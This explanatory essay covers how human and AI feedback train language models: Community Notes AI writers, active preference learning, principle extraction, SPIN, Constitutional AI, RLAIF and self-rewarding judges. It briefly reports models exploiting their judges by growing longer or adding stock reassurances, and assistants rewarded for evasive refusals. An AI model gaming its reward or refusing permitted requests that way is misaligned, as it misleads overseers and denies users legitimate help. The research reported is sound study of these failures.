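### AI writers and human raters on X

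In all of these projects, the evaluators worked to the developers' instructions. Community Notes relies on volunteers, and its scoring method looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. X's algorithm then fits the formula

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous rater u is, and f_u · f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the slant of note n. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, and X publishes notes that score above a threshold.

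Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of −1 or +1. If one side gives a note an average rating of 0.9 and the other side gives it 0.1, the formula fits with a slant of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of only 0.1. A second note that both sides rate at 0.8 has no slant and a score of 0.4. The second note would win even if the side that liked the first were ten times as large, although the first note's average rating would then be higher, at 0.83. (The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

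In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed that both AI systems and people write notes but only people rate them. They also suggested training the AI writers on the ratings. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a note, and the AI would be rewarded according to the helpfulness score calculated from those predictions. They warned that such training could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or notes in a single bland style. Human writers might also lose interest, and the number of notes could overwhelm the raters.

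X admitted the first AI writer that September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, describes its rules. An AI writer has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes before raters see any of its work. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

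AI writers soon produced a large share of the notes. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* that, as of November, one bot had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator. The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. The daily number of helpful notes from humans and AI combined grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

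People still write notes. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had no note from an AI, while 42% had none from a human writer. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics or where a writer needs to understand nuances. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes a format X has tested in which an AI drafts a note on request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

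The Community Writer uses a version of the selection loop. Miller and colleagues trained one of its two writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Each model writes up to three drafts for a post, and another model picks the best. Other models then predict whether raters will approve of it. The system submitted notes for only 12% to 30% of the posts it had drafted notes for, depending on how strongly users had signalled that the posts needed one. It can also withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts that the note will fail. People's ratings determine which notes X publishes, but people rate only the Community Writer drafts that AI judges have selected.

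It's harder to tell whether raters prefer AI notes to human ones, because AI and human writers choose different posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) instead compared notes on the same posts, and found that 18.0% of 1,332 human notes reached helpful status, compared with 13.1% of 1,614 notes by the researchers' own AI writer.

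The individual ratings in this experiment nevertheless favoured the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Timing partly explains why fewer AI notes succeeded. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged slightly higher than human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the share that reached helpful status did not differ significantly.

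These figures all measure approval rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers. Slanted writing may be less likely to win approval from people who usually disagree than from a single group, but requiring their approval gives less protection against errors that nobody notices.

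Human attention is the system's main limit. R Street Institute found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each successful note, while human writers needed 908, and that most notes of either kind never received enough ratings for a verdict. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a 2026 newsletter post by the builder of one AI writer, puts the share of notes without enough ratings at about 87%. Agreement is especially rare on partisan subjects. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, users and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, but only about 2% had reached helpful status when the builder checked.

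The quota makes this worse because it penalizes writers who choose subjects on which raters disagree. The builder's bot began to write about health as well as elections so that it could publish more, and its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well. In October 2026, the watchdog NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false claims it identified about the US midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Requiring agreement across political divides may give published notes more legitimacy, but it keeps many accurate corrections from appearing.

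### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Paid evaluators are scarce as well. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of evaluators' time, and doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Active preference learning selects which pairs of answers people should compare, to get more from the same number of comparisons.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that developers should ask humans about the pairs whose winner is still uncertain. Many existing methods instead ask about the pairs whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Suppose the model estimates that answer A's reward is 2.0 higher than answer B's, with a margin of error of 1.5. The true difference probably lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so A almost certainly wins and another human judgement would add little. For a second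 pair, the estimated difference is 0.1 with a margin of 0.6, so the true difference probably lies between -0.5 and 0.7 and either answer could win. Zhao and Jun's approach would therefore ask about the second pair, even though the first has the wider margin.

Their simpler algorithm repeats three steps. It fits a reward model to the comparisons so far, calculates

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

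for every pair, and asks a person about the pair with the highest value. In the example, the values are −0.5 and 0.5, so it chooses the second pair.

The savings can be large when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, in which the true difference is a small number ε for one pair and 1 for the others. If a method reduces uncertainty equally everywhere, the number of comparisons it needs grows like d/ε², because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one requires. Their method needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, although the real numbers also depend on constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun report that their methods also needed fewer comparisons than existing ones on real preference data.

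On X, the Community Writer submits notes that are likely to succeed and withdraws those likely to fail, so each human rating leads to more published notes. Zhao and Jun's method would instead send raters the borderline cases. Those ratings would be more useful for training a reward model, but each would lead to fewer published notes.

Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that a fixed formula describes people's choices and that the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. Getting a near-tie right therefore counts as much as getting an obvious case right, even though picking the wrong one of two almost equally good answers does little harm. Near-ties also require more judgements, since halving the difference between two answers roughly quadruples the number needed to tell them apart, and people are most likely to choose differently on them when asked again. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more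 accurate reward model improves the generator that trains on it.

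## The case for having the AI study why answers won

Choosing comparisons carefully gets more information from human judgements, but a choice between two answers still carries at most one bit. It shows which answer won, but not whether the winner was more accurate, better organised or just shorter. A correct reason for the win shows what the generator should change. It can also apply to new prompts, since "explain why the event matters" is as useful for an article about a trade dispute as for one about a plane.

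An AI that works out for itself why an answer won sees only the two answers and the verdict, so its only new evidence about the evaluator is that choice. It can use background knowledge about what people usually like to guess the reason, but one choice isn't enough to show which of many guesses is right. Picking out one of eight equally plausible reasons takes three bits of information, which means at least three more choices, and more if evaluators are inconsistent. The AI therefore has to check its reasons against other human choices.

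### Three reasons and one survivor

Suppose an evaluator prefers a journalist's summary of the Solar Impulse 2 article to the generator's. Both explain that bad weather has kept the plane in Chongqing. The journalist's version is shorter, gives the date of the landing and mentions that the team wants to fly around the world without fuel. The model reads both summaries and the evaluator's choice, then drafts three possible reasons for it: people prefer the shorter summary, the one with more exact dates and numbers, or the one that explains why the event matters.

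All three fit this choice. To tell them apart, developers use held-out choices, which are human choices that the model didn't see when it drafted the reasons. The model goes through 40 held-out pairs of summaries of other articles. For each pair, it works out whether a reason applies and which summary it favours. The results might look like this:

| Reason | Pairs it applies to | Correct | Wrong |
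|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 36 | 17 | 19 |
| More dates and numbers | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Explains why the event matters | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Coin flips would get at least 6 of 10 pairs right 38% of the time, so the result for dates and numbers means little. They would get at least 20 of 25 right only 0.2% of the time, so the reason about why the event matters becomes a rule.

In the next round, developers can put the rule into the generator's instructions. They can also have the generator revise its old summaries to follow the rule, then train it to prefer the revised versions. People should still compare the new summaries with the old ones, because a rule that predicts choices among existing answers can fail when the generator takes it further, for example by adding a sentence about historic importance to every summary.

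Luck becomes a bigger problem when the model tests many reasons. If it tested 400 worthless reasons that each applied to 25 pairs, we would expect about one to match the human choice in at least 20 pairs by chance. Developers then need another set of human choices to check the reasons that pass.

### Extracting principles from many choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) automated a procedure like this. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which people write the principles in advance. Here, a language model looks at pairs of answers with the winner marked and proposes principles that would explain each choice. An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then uses each remaining principle to predict the recorded choices. Finally, the procedure discards principles that don't help predict the choices or that apply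 to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions. In the Solar Impulse example, the scores would be 15 for explaining why the event matters, 2 for dates and numbers, and −2 for length.

Testing and filtering made the biggest difference. Without these steps, the principles were no better than chance at predicting choices that went against the model's own preferences.

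The researchers extracted principles from 65 human choices and used them to predict 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well without the principles, because its preferences already matched most of the evaluators'. The researchers then reversed every choice, making the losing answer the winner. GPT-4o picked the new winner only 27% of the time without principles, but 66% of the time with principles extracted from other reversed choices. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same principles. Extracted principles therefore seem most useful where people's preferences differ from the model's, provided the model is capable enough to act against its own.

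A principle can predict people's choices and still make a bad rule. In two large datasets, a preference for "overly lengthy" answers predicted 57% to 58% of the choices where it applied. In a third, a preference for numbered lists predicted 73%, although it applied to only 12% of pairs. Somebody has to decide whether such a principle describes what people want or a weakness in how they judge. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a principle may match people's choices without being the reason for them.

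A list of principles also lacks a rule for combining them. Suppose two principles favour answer A and a third, the most reliable so far, favours answer B. A majority vote picks A, but following the most reliable principle picks B. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared such procedures on three datasets with six language models. When a language model judged by the whole list, it agreed with a majority vote of the same principles on only 73% of pairs. The language model correctly predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, and the majority vote 60.7%.

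The models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time when the researchers ran it again. A principle may therefore affect training differently from how its writers intended, depending on which model applies it.

Clifford and colleagues got better results by discarding weak principles early and rewriting doubtful ones using examples of their successes and failures. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%, and their accuracy rose to 65.5% and 64.6%, respectively. Both still got about a third of human choices wrong, compared with half for guessing. Inconsistent evaluators probably account for some of these errors, but the principles are a poor replacement for the people who made the choices.

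Other methods turn the reasons into a reward. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model drafts five rubrics, or lists of criteria, for each recorded choice, then refines or discards any that don't reproduce the original verdict. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar filter on criteria drawn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and trains a model on the criteria that pass so that it can write rubrics. These filters test a rubric on the pair that produced it. All three reasons in the Solar Impulse example would pass such a test, which is much easier than a test on held-out choices.

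### Training on reasons

Developers can also train the generator on the reasons themselves. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had language models explain why the winner of each comparison had won, and added a term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − γ · log p(reason | prompt, w beats l)

The formula comes from a basic rule of probability, that the chance of w winning for a particular reason is the chance of w winning multiplied by the chance of that reason given the win. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, and γ sets the weight of the reason. The generator learns to favour the winner and to explain why it won.

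Plain DPO needed 9,000 comparisons from the Orca dataset to reach a win rate of about 60% against the model it started from. With reasons added, 3,000 were enough, and the win rate eventually rose above 66%. The generator trained with plain DPO also seems to have learned the wrong preference about length. The winning answers in Orca were shorter on average than the losing ones, yet this generator wrote answers more than five times as long as the one trained with reasons. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness.

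General reasons, such as clarity or directness, worked faster than detailed ones, perhaps because they apply to more prompts. The reasons also had to be correct. When the researchers shuffled them so that each explained the wrong comparison, the resulting generator won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. A generator trained on reversed reasons won 10%. These losses suggest that bad reasons make the generator worse rather than just failing to improve it.

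Just and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The gap between a model's error on its training comparisons and its error on new ones is at most about

√(2σ² · K / n)

where n is the number of comparisons, σ measures how much the errors vary, and K is the information that the model retains from its training data. A model trained without reasons may memorise details of the answers that have nothing to do with why one won. A good reason directs it to what matters, which reduces K. Halving K halves the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee. But this compares upper limits on the gap, and the actual gaps may differ. The theory also describes a model that can see the reason when it predicts a choice, and no reason is available for a new pair of answers.

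GPT-4o judged the answers in these experiments, so the win rates show only that reasons helped the generator produce answers that an AI judge preferred. People might have chosen differently.

Reasons can also improve the AI judge. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had a judge write out its reasoning before each verdict, and used DPO to train it to favor reasoning that reached the recorded verdict over reasoning that didn't. When a user asked for two ocean animals, for example, the untrained judge chose an answer that named three because it was more detailed, while the trained judge chose the one that named two.

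On new comparisons from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for training, the trained judge matched 73.9% of the verdicts, about as many as an ordinary reward model. Its advantage appeared on RewardBench, a test with other kinds of tasks, where it scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge and 78.9% for a judge trained to give verdicts without reasoning. Training only on successful reasoning hardly changed the untrained judge's results, so the judge seems to have needed failed attempts for contrast.

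Mahan and colleagues also tried showing a model the verdict first and having it write a justification. A judge trained on these justifications did equally well on UltraFeedback but worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that the justifications differed too much from the reasoning the judge would have produced itself. The model in the Solar Impulse example also drafts its reasons after learning which answer won, so this result is another argument for testing those reasons on held-out choices. However, UltraFeedback's verdicts came from an AI, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn an evaluator's verdicts by reasoning, but it doesn't show that a judge can learn people's verdicts this way.

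### Reasons from people

People can also give their reasons directly, which provides evidence an AI could not get from the choice alone. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), evaluators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It lacks depth or useful detail". The generator then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair, with the new version as the winner and the previous one as the loser.

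Highlighting increased the time evaluators needed to compare two answers by only 9%, from 419 seconds to 455. They had to read both answers carefully in either case. They disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so two marked answers gave about nine training pairs in addition to the choice itself.

The team trained versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and four people compared the results. The version trained on rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, while the one trained on ordinary choices reached 1465. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the first version's answers about 73% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 263 comparisons across seven models, and the 95% confidence interval for the rating difference runs from 4 to 247 points. Most of the gain came from pairing the original answer with the fully revised one (1612), and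 the intermediate steps added little.

CH-Wang and colleagues compare ordinary selection to Darwinian evolution, which can only favour traits that already exist. Their method is closer to Lamarck's theory, in which organisms adapt during their lives and pass on the changes. Selection spreads a good answer slowly if the generator rarely writes it, but a revision based on a person's criticism may produce that answer immediately.

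Nobody checked whether each rewrite was an improvement, though, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may have been worse than the originals. Evaluators rarely marked exactly the same passages, but the researchers see this as variety rather than disagreement, since nobody had to mark everything they disliked. They suggest that an AI could do the marking in future, but some human feedback may still be necessary to check that the answers reflect what people value.

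### Discussing a choice before writing

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which two AI models discuss each stored human choice before one of them writes a new answer. The researchers applied it to questions about images. The two models, a generator and a critic, start as copies of the same model. The critic looks at two answers and explains which one it thinks people preferred. The generator reads this explanation, with the verdict removed, and gives its own analysis and verdict. The critic then reconsiders.

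Each verdict earns a point if it matches the human choice and loses one if it doesn't. The critic gets an extra half point for correcting its own mistake and loses an extra point for abandoning a correct verdict. If the generator and the critic both end up agreeing with the human choice, the generator uses their discussion to improve the winning answer. The critic compares the new version with the old one, and its choice determines the generator's reward. Cases where either model's final verdict was wrong can go back into a queue for another attempt.

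Average scores on eight measures of answer quality rose by 2.4 points for models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, and by 3.5 points for models with 8 billion. These were the best results of any method tested at the two larger sizes. At the smallest size, DPO and another common training method did better, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to benefit from the discussion. GPT-4.1 scored the answers on tests that needed a judge.

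In training, the critic's verdicts were less accurate after its discussion with the generator than before, so the discussion sometimes changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Better judging also did not guarantee better writing. At 4 billion parameters, two standard reinforcement learning methods produced models that predicted human choices more accurately, but their writing improved less.

Agreement with the human choice is also weak evidence that the models found the right reason. If both models guessed independently at random, they would both match it a quarter of the time. The human choice determines which discussions lead to a new answer, but only the critic, not a person, judges whether that answer is better.

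### Learning from human answers without reasons

A generator can also learn from human answers that nobody has explained or even judged. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which pairs a human-written answer to each prompt with one from the generator's previous version. Training always treats the human answer as the winner, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. The improved generator then writes new losing answers to pair with the same human answers, and training repeats. The paper reports better results than some models achieved with additional human data or AI feedback.

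The signal fades as the generator improves. At the start of a round, every pair has the same influence on training. An answer x becomes more likely each time it appears as the human answer and less likely each time it appears as the generator's. On average, these effects leave

net push on x ∝ p_human(x) − p_generator(x)

Suppose people explain why an event matters in 60% of their summaries and the generator does so in 20%, a difference of 40 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 2 points when the generator reaches 58%, and at 60% there is nothing left to learn about this habit.

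Once the generator's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, more training can't help. Let u be β times the difference between the log-ratios of the two answers in the DPO loss. Each answer is now equally likely to be the human one, so the expected loss for the pair is the average of −log σ(u) and −log σ(−u). This average is at least log 2, and equals log 2 only when u is zero. The loss is already log 2 when the round begins, so training can't lower it.

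The SPIN paper proves that training settles only when the generator matches the human data, and acknowledges that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the generator can get. At that limit, the generator reproduces the full range of what the writers produced, including their mistakes. If 10% of the human answers contain a serious error, a perfectly trained generator will make such errors in 10% of its answers.

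### When people can stop writing answers

Human answers can stay useful for longer if an evaluator picks out the good ones. Even if people write worse answers than the generator on average, some of their answers will win, as experts' answers did in GDPval, and the generator can learn from those.

Beating a single generated answer is a low standard for human answers, because the generator can easily write many. If human answers came from the same distribution as the generator's, one of them would beat the best of 100 generated answers only about 1% of the time, as often as one more generated answer would. Developers can therefore stop buying human answers as examples for a kind of task once those answers beat the generator's best candidate no more often than another generated answer would, and the reasons drawn from their wins no longer improve later rounds. They may still want some human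 answers as reference data to preserve variety.

This test needs an evaluator who can tell which answer is better. An evaluator who overlooks the extra accuracy of an expert's answer would conclude too early that experts have nothing left to teach.

Human choices can also make the generator much better than the people whose writing it learned from. Suppose it has caught up with them, and 10% of its answers contain a serious error, the same share as in theirs. SPIN can't improve it any further, but an evaluator who reliably spots these errors can still choose between two generated answers. The winner contains an error only if both answers do, which happens 1% of the time if the errors are independent.

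A model that writes as well as people may not judge as well as they do. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, the models that judged best were not the ones that improved most as writers. An AI that studies why answers won also needs human choices to test its reasons. Some of those choices must be new, because each round of training can produce new kinds of answers.

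## The case for letting AI judge AI

Collecting new human choices for every round is slow and expensive. An AI judge could compare the generator's latest answers immediately and for much less money, and it might detect errors that people miss. Researchers have tested several versions of this idea since 2022. People still contribute to all of them, though often not as judges.

### Why AI should judge

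The simplest argument for AI judges is that they cost less than people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated the price of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. At 2023 prices, GPT-4 cost about $0.06, including a short explanation and a second reading with the summaries in reverse order. A commercial labelling service charged about $0.67 for a person to read the same text. At those rates, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would cost about $3,900 with GPT-4 and $43,000 with people. The human figure leaves out the cost of training evaluators, and experts would charge more.

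An AI judge is also faster. It can score each new answer while training runs, so developers don't have to wait for the next weekly batch of human comparisons. If developers change their minds about what they want, they can have the AI judge all the old pairs again.

A written standard is easier to inspect than a large set of human verdicts, because anyone can read a page of principles and object to one of them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that nobody can read tens of thousands of verdicts and understand their combined effect on a model.

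Using one AI judge avoids the disagreements among many human judges, but the AI can still contradict itself, which weakens the argument that AI judging is more consistent. Lee and colleagues showed AI judges pairs of summaries twice, swapping the order the second time. The largest version of Google's model PaLM 2 contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scores for two answers conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges.

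The most ambitious argument is that human judgement will eventually limit how good a generator can get. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that AI with superhuman abilities will need superhuman feedback. An AI judge with broad knowledge might have caught the small mistakes in the etymology of "gaol" that most readers would miss. Some early evidence comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which found that AI criticism helped people evaluate summaries. But as Bai and colleagues note, AI supervision works only if the judge's abilities keep pace with the generator's and the judge still has the goals its developers intended.

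### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed constitutional AI to train a harmless assistant without human judgments about harm. The researchers started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, using human comparisons of its answers, so it readily answered dangerous requests.

In the first stage, the assistant corrects itself. Suppose someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers pick one of 16 written principles at random and use it to ask the assistant what is harmful about its reply. The assistant answers that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it advises against the idea. After four rounds of criticism and revision with different principles, the researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the revised replies,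 mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, another model replaces the human evaluator. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and the evaluator chooses A or B according to a principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If it gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 20%, with the rest on other words, the recorded preference for A is 60/80, or 75%. These preferences train a reward model, and reinforcement learning continues as usual.

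When the judge reasoned step by step before deciding, it assigned nearly all the probability to one answer every time, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

People still wrote the principles, the sample verdicts that showed the AI judge what to do, and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. They also made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, because the AI judged only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group of people should revise them.

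Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on AI verdicts less harmful than one trained on human verdicts about harm, at a given level of helpfulness. But the test favoured the AI judge, because the assistant trained on human verdicts had learned an outdated standard. Those verdicts came from an earlier project that asked only for the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. The result is good evidence that written principles let developers change a standard quickly, but weaker evidence that AI judges harm better than people do.

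The AI judge did not prevent overoptimisation either. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Human and AI feedback compared

Training against an AI judge's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee and colleagues at Google compared it with human feedback on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took existing human comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic and had the largest PaLM 2 model judge the same pairs of answers. They trained one reward model on the human verdicts and another on the AI verdicts, then used each to train a copy of the same generator, a much smaller PaLM 2 model.

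Three people judged the answers in each case. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the different generators' answers without ties. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe. The trained generators tended to write longer answers, so the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

| Task and measure | Result | Adjusted for length |
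|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
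| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers from starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers after human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers after AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

Human and AI feedback showed no statistically significant difference for summaries or helpful dialogue, but AI feedback had a significant advantage for harmless dialogue.

Generators trained on AI verdicts were as popular as those trained on human verdicts, even though the AI verdicts were less accurate at predicting individual human choices. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI verdicts predicted 67.8% of new human choices, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human verdicts. For summaries, the figures were 74.2% and 79.3%. The judge itself agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with each other on 73% to 77%, but the judge's test included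 only pairs where the human evaluator had been confident, which are easier.

Human choices also influenced the AI feedback, because the researchers tried several sets of instructions for the judge and used the ones that best reproduced human verdicts. They collected AI verdicts only once for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI feedback would still match human feedback after many selection rounds.

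Smaller judges agreed with people less often, but their judgments were still useful for training. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched 62.7% of human choices on summaries. Training a generator of the same size on its judgments produced summaries that people preferred to the starting model's 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and had the small judge score every answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

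score = Σ i · P(i)

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the score is 7.1, which is more informative than a single whole number. People preferred summaries from the model trained on these scores to the starting model's 74% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figure was 66%, and the judge was the same model as the generator before this training. A model can therefore improve by training on its own judgements, at least for a while.

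### Models that reward themselves

In the helpful dialogue experiment, the judge stayed fixed while the generator changed. Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University used one model to both generate and judge answers, so that each round of training could also improve the judge.

They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

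1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO.

The wording of the scale greatly affected how often the model agreed with people. The chosen scale adds a point for each of five criteria, such as addressing a substantial part of the question. Before any training in judging, a model using this scale matched 65.1% of human rankings between two answers. With a scale that described five levels of overall quality, it matched only 26.6%, perhaps because it gave many answers the same score.

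The human-approved judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7% without new examples of judging. Most of the improvement came from human rankings, but the judge also improved slightly without more of them.

The answers also improved, according to GPT-4. It preferred the model's answers after the first round to the earlier ones in 55.5% of comparisons and the earlier ones in 11.7%, with the rest tied. After the second round, the new answers won 47.7% of comparisons and lost 12.5%. But the average answer also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may explain part of the gain. In a small human check, the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts followed the same trend.

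The model's mathematics hardly improved, and its accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

A simplified case shows why a model may struggle to correct itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for one round of selection gives

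p_(t+1)(x) ∝ p_t(x) · e^(log p_t(x)) = p_t(x)²

If one answer has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the more likely answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This makes the model more reliable if that answer is correct, but otherwise it repeats the same mistake more often. The judge in the Meta experiment applies written criteria rather than just reporting its own probabilities, so it could in principle choose a good answer that it rarely writes. Yuan and colleagues tested only two rounds of self-rewarding and expect the improvement to level off in practice.

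### Judges trained without human verdicts

Developers can also train a judge on pairs of answers in which they made one worse on purpose, so they already know which is better. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) produced the worse answer by having a model write a good answer to a slightly different question. They didn't ask the model for a bad answer directly because it might be too easy to spot.

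Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of why Solar Impulse 2 is stuck in Chongqing. The model answers it, then changes the prompt to ask about the plane's pilots and writes a good answer to that. The second answer may be accurate and fluent, but it's a poor answer to the original prompt, so a judge should prefer the first.

The judge then evaluates each pair up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning before each verdict. The researchers keep one explanation that reached the intended verdict and discard the pair if none did. They fine-tune the original model on the explanations they kept, use the resulting judge to evaluate the pairs again, and repeat. A better judge gets more of the difficult pairs right, so the next round has more training examples.

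After five rounds of training, a Llama 3 model's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Its largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 58.9% to 84.2%. A judge trained in a similar way on about 10,000 human annotations scored lower overall, at 85.6%, but higher on reasoning, at 86.7% compared with the first model's 81.0%.

The gain was much smaller on another test, MT-Bench, which compares the judge's verdicts with people's choices between chatbot answers. Agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. Learning to spot an answer to the wrong question may not help much when both answers are relevant and people prefer one for subtler reasons.

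The method also depends on earlier human work. People wrote the 20,582 prompts the researchers selected, and Meta had already trained the Llama 3 model on human comparisons. The experiment shows that a judge can improve without new human verdicts, but not that it could have learned to judge without any.

### Better judging or a better teacher?

AI feedback may seem to work better than it does because the judge is often a stronger model than the one that wrote the generator's first training examples. Many open models, for example, first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on choices made by GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* by asking what would happen if the models simply imitated GPT-4's answers.

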